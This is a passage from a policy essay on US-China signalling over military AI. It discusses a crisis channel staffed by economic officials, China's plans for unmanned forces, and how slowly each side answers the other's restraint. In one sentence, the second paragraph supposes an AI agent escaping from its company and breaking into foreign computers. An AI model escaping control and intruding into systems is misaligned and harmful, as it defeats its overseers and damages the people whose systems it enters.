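China's past conduct gives some reason to doubt that it would use the channel quickly. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had also cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Chinese leaders have tended to withhold contact when they are angry, which defeats the purpose of a crisis channel.

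Another doubt is that the negotiators are economic officials. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and China's commerce ministry describes the first session as part of the trade talks. Such officials may be well placed to handle an AI agent that escapes from a company and breaks into foreign computers, but they are less likely to know why a military drone fired or whether a targeting program misread an image. Unless the two militaries take part, the channel may work best for incidents that are unlikely to start a war.

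### Changed statements, unchanged plans

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published the best kind of evidence that a rival's promise of restraint changed its plans. That would be an official citing the promise as a reason to build less, or a programme slowing down soon afterwards. The Pentagon's January strategy mentions no Chinese promise, although China had been calling for human control for years. In March 2026, 16 months after Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear decisions, China adopted a five-year plan in which it promised to speed up work on unmanned and intelligent forces. Senator Mike Rounds was alarmed by China's progress just weeks after Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding.

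This is roughly what the theory of costly signals predicts. None of the governments' promises would have been hard for an aggressive state to make, and the one act of restraint that required a large sacrifice came from a company that the government then punished. The record therefore shows that easy promises had little visible effect. It provides almost no evidence of how China would respond to a promise that required a large sacrifice, because the United States has not made one.

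Some effects may also be hidden. China could have changed its plans for nuclear command after 2024 without telling anyone, and an official who has become slightly less suspicious has no reason to announce it. The agreements of September and November are too recent to have influenced a published budget.

China responded much faster to bad news about the United States than to reassuring news. Its defence ministry commented on the Pentagon's demands within two weeks of the action against Anthropic, whereas two years passed between the American commitment on nuclear decisions and the joint statement with Xi. This is partly because a leader's pledge takes long negotiation, while a spokesman can criticise a rival in an afternoon. Even so, an American president's promises will probably take longer to register in Beijing than his officials' boasts.
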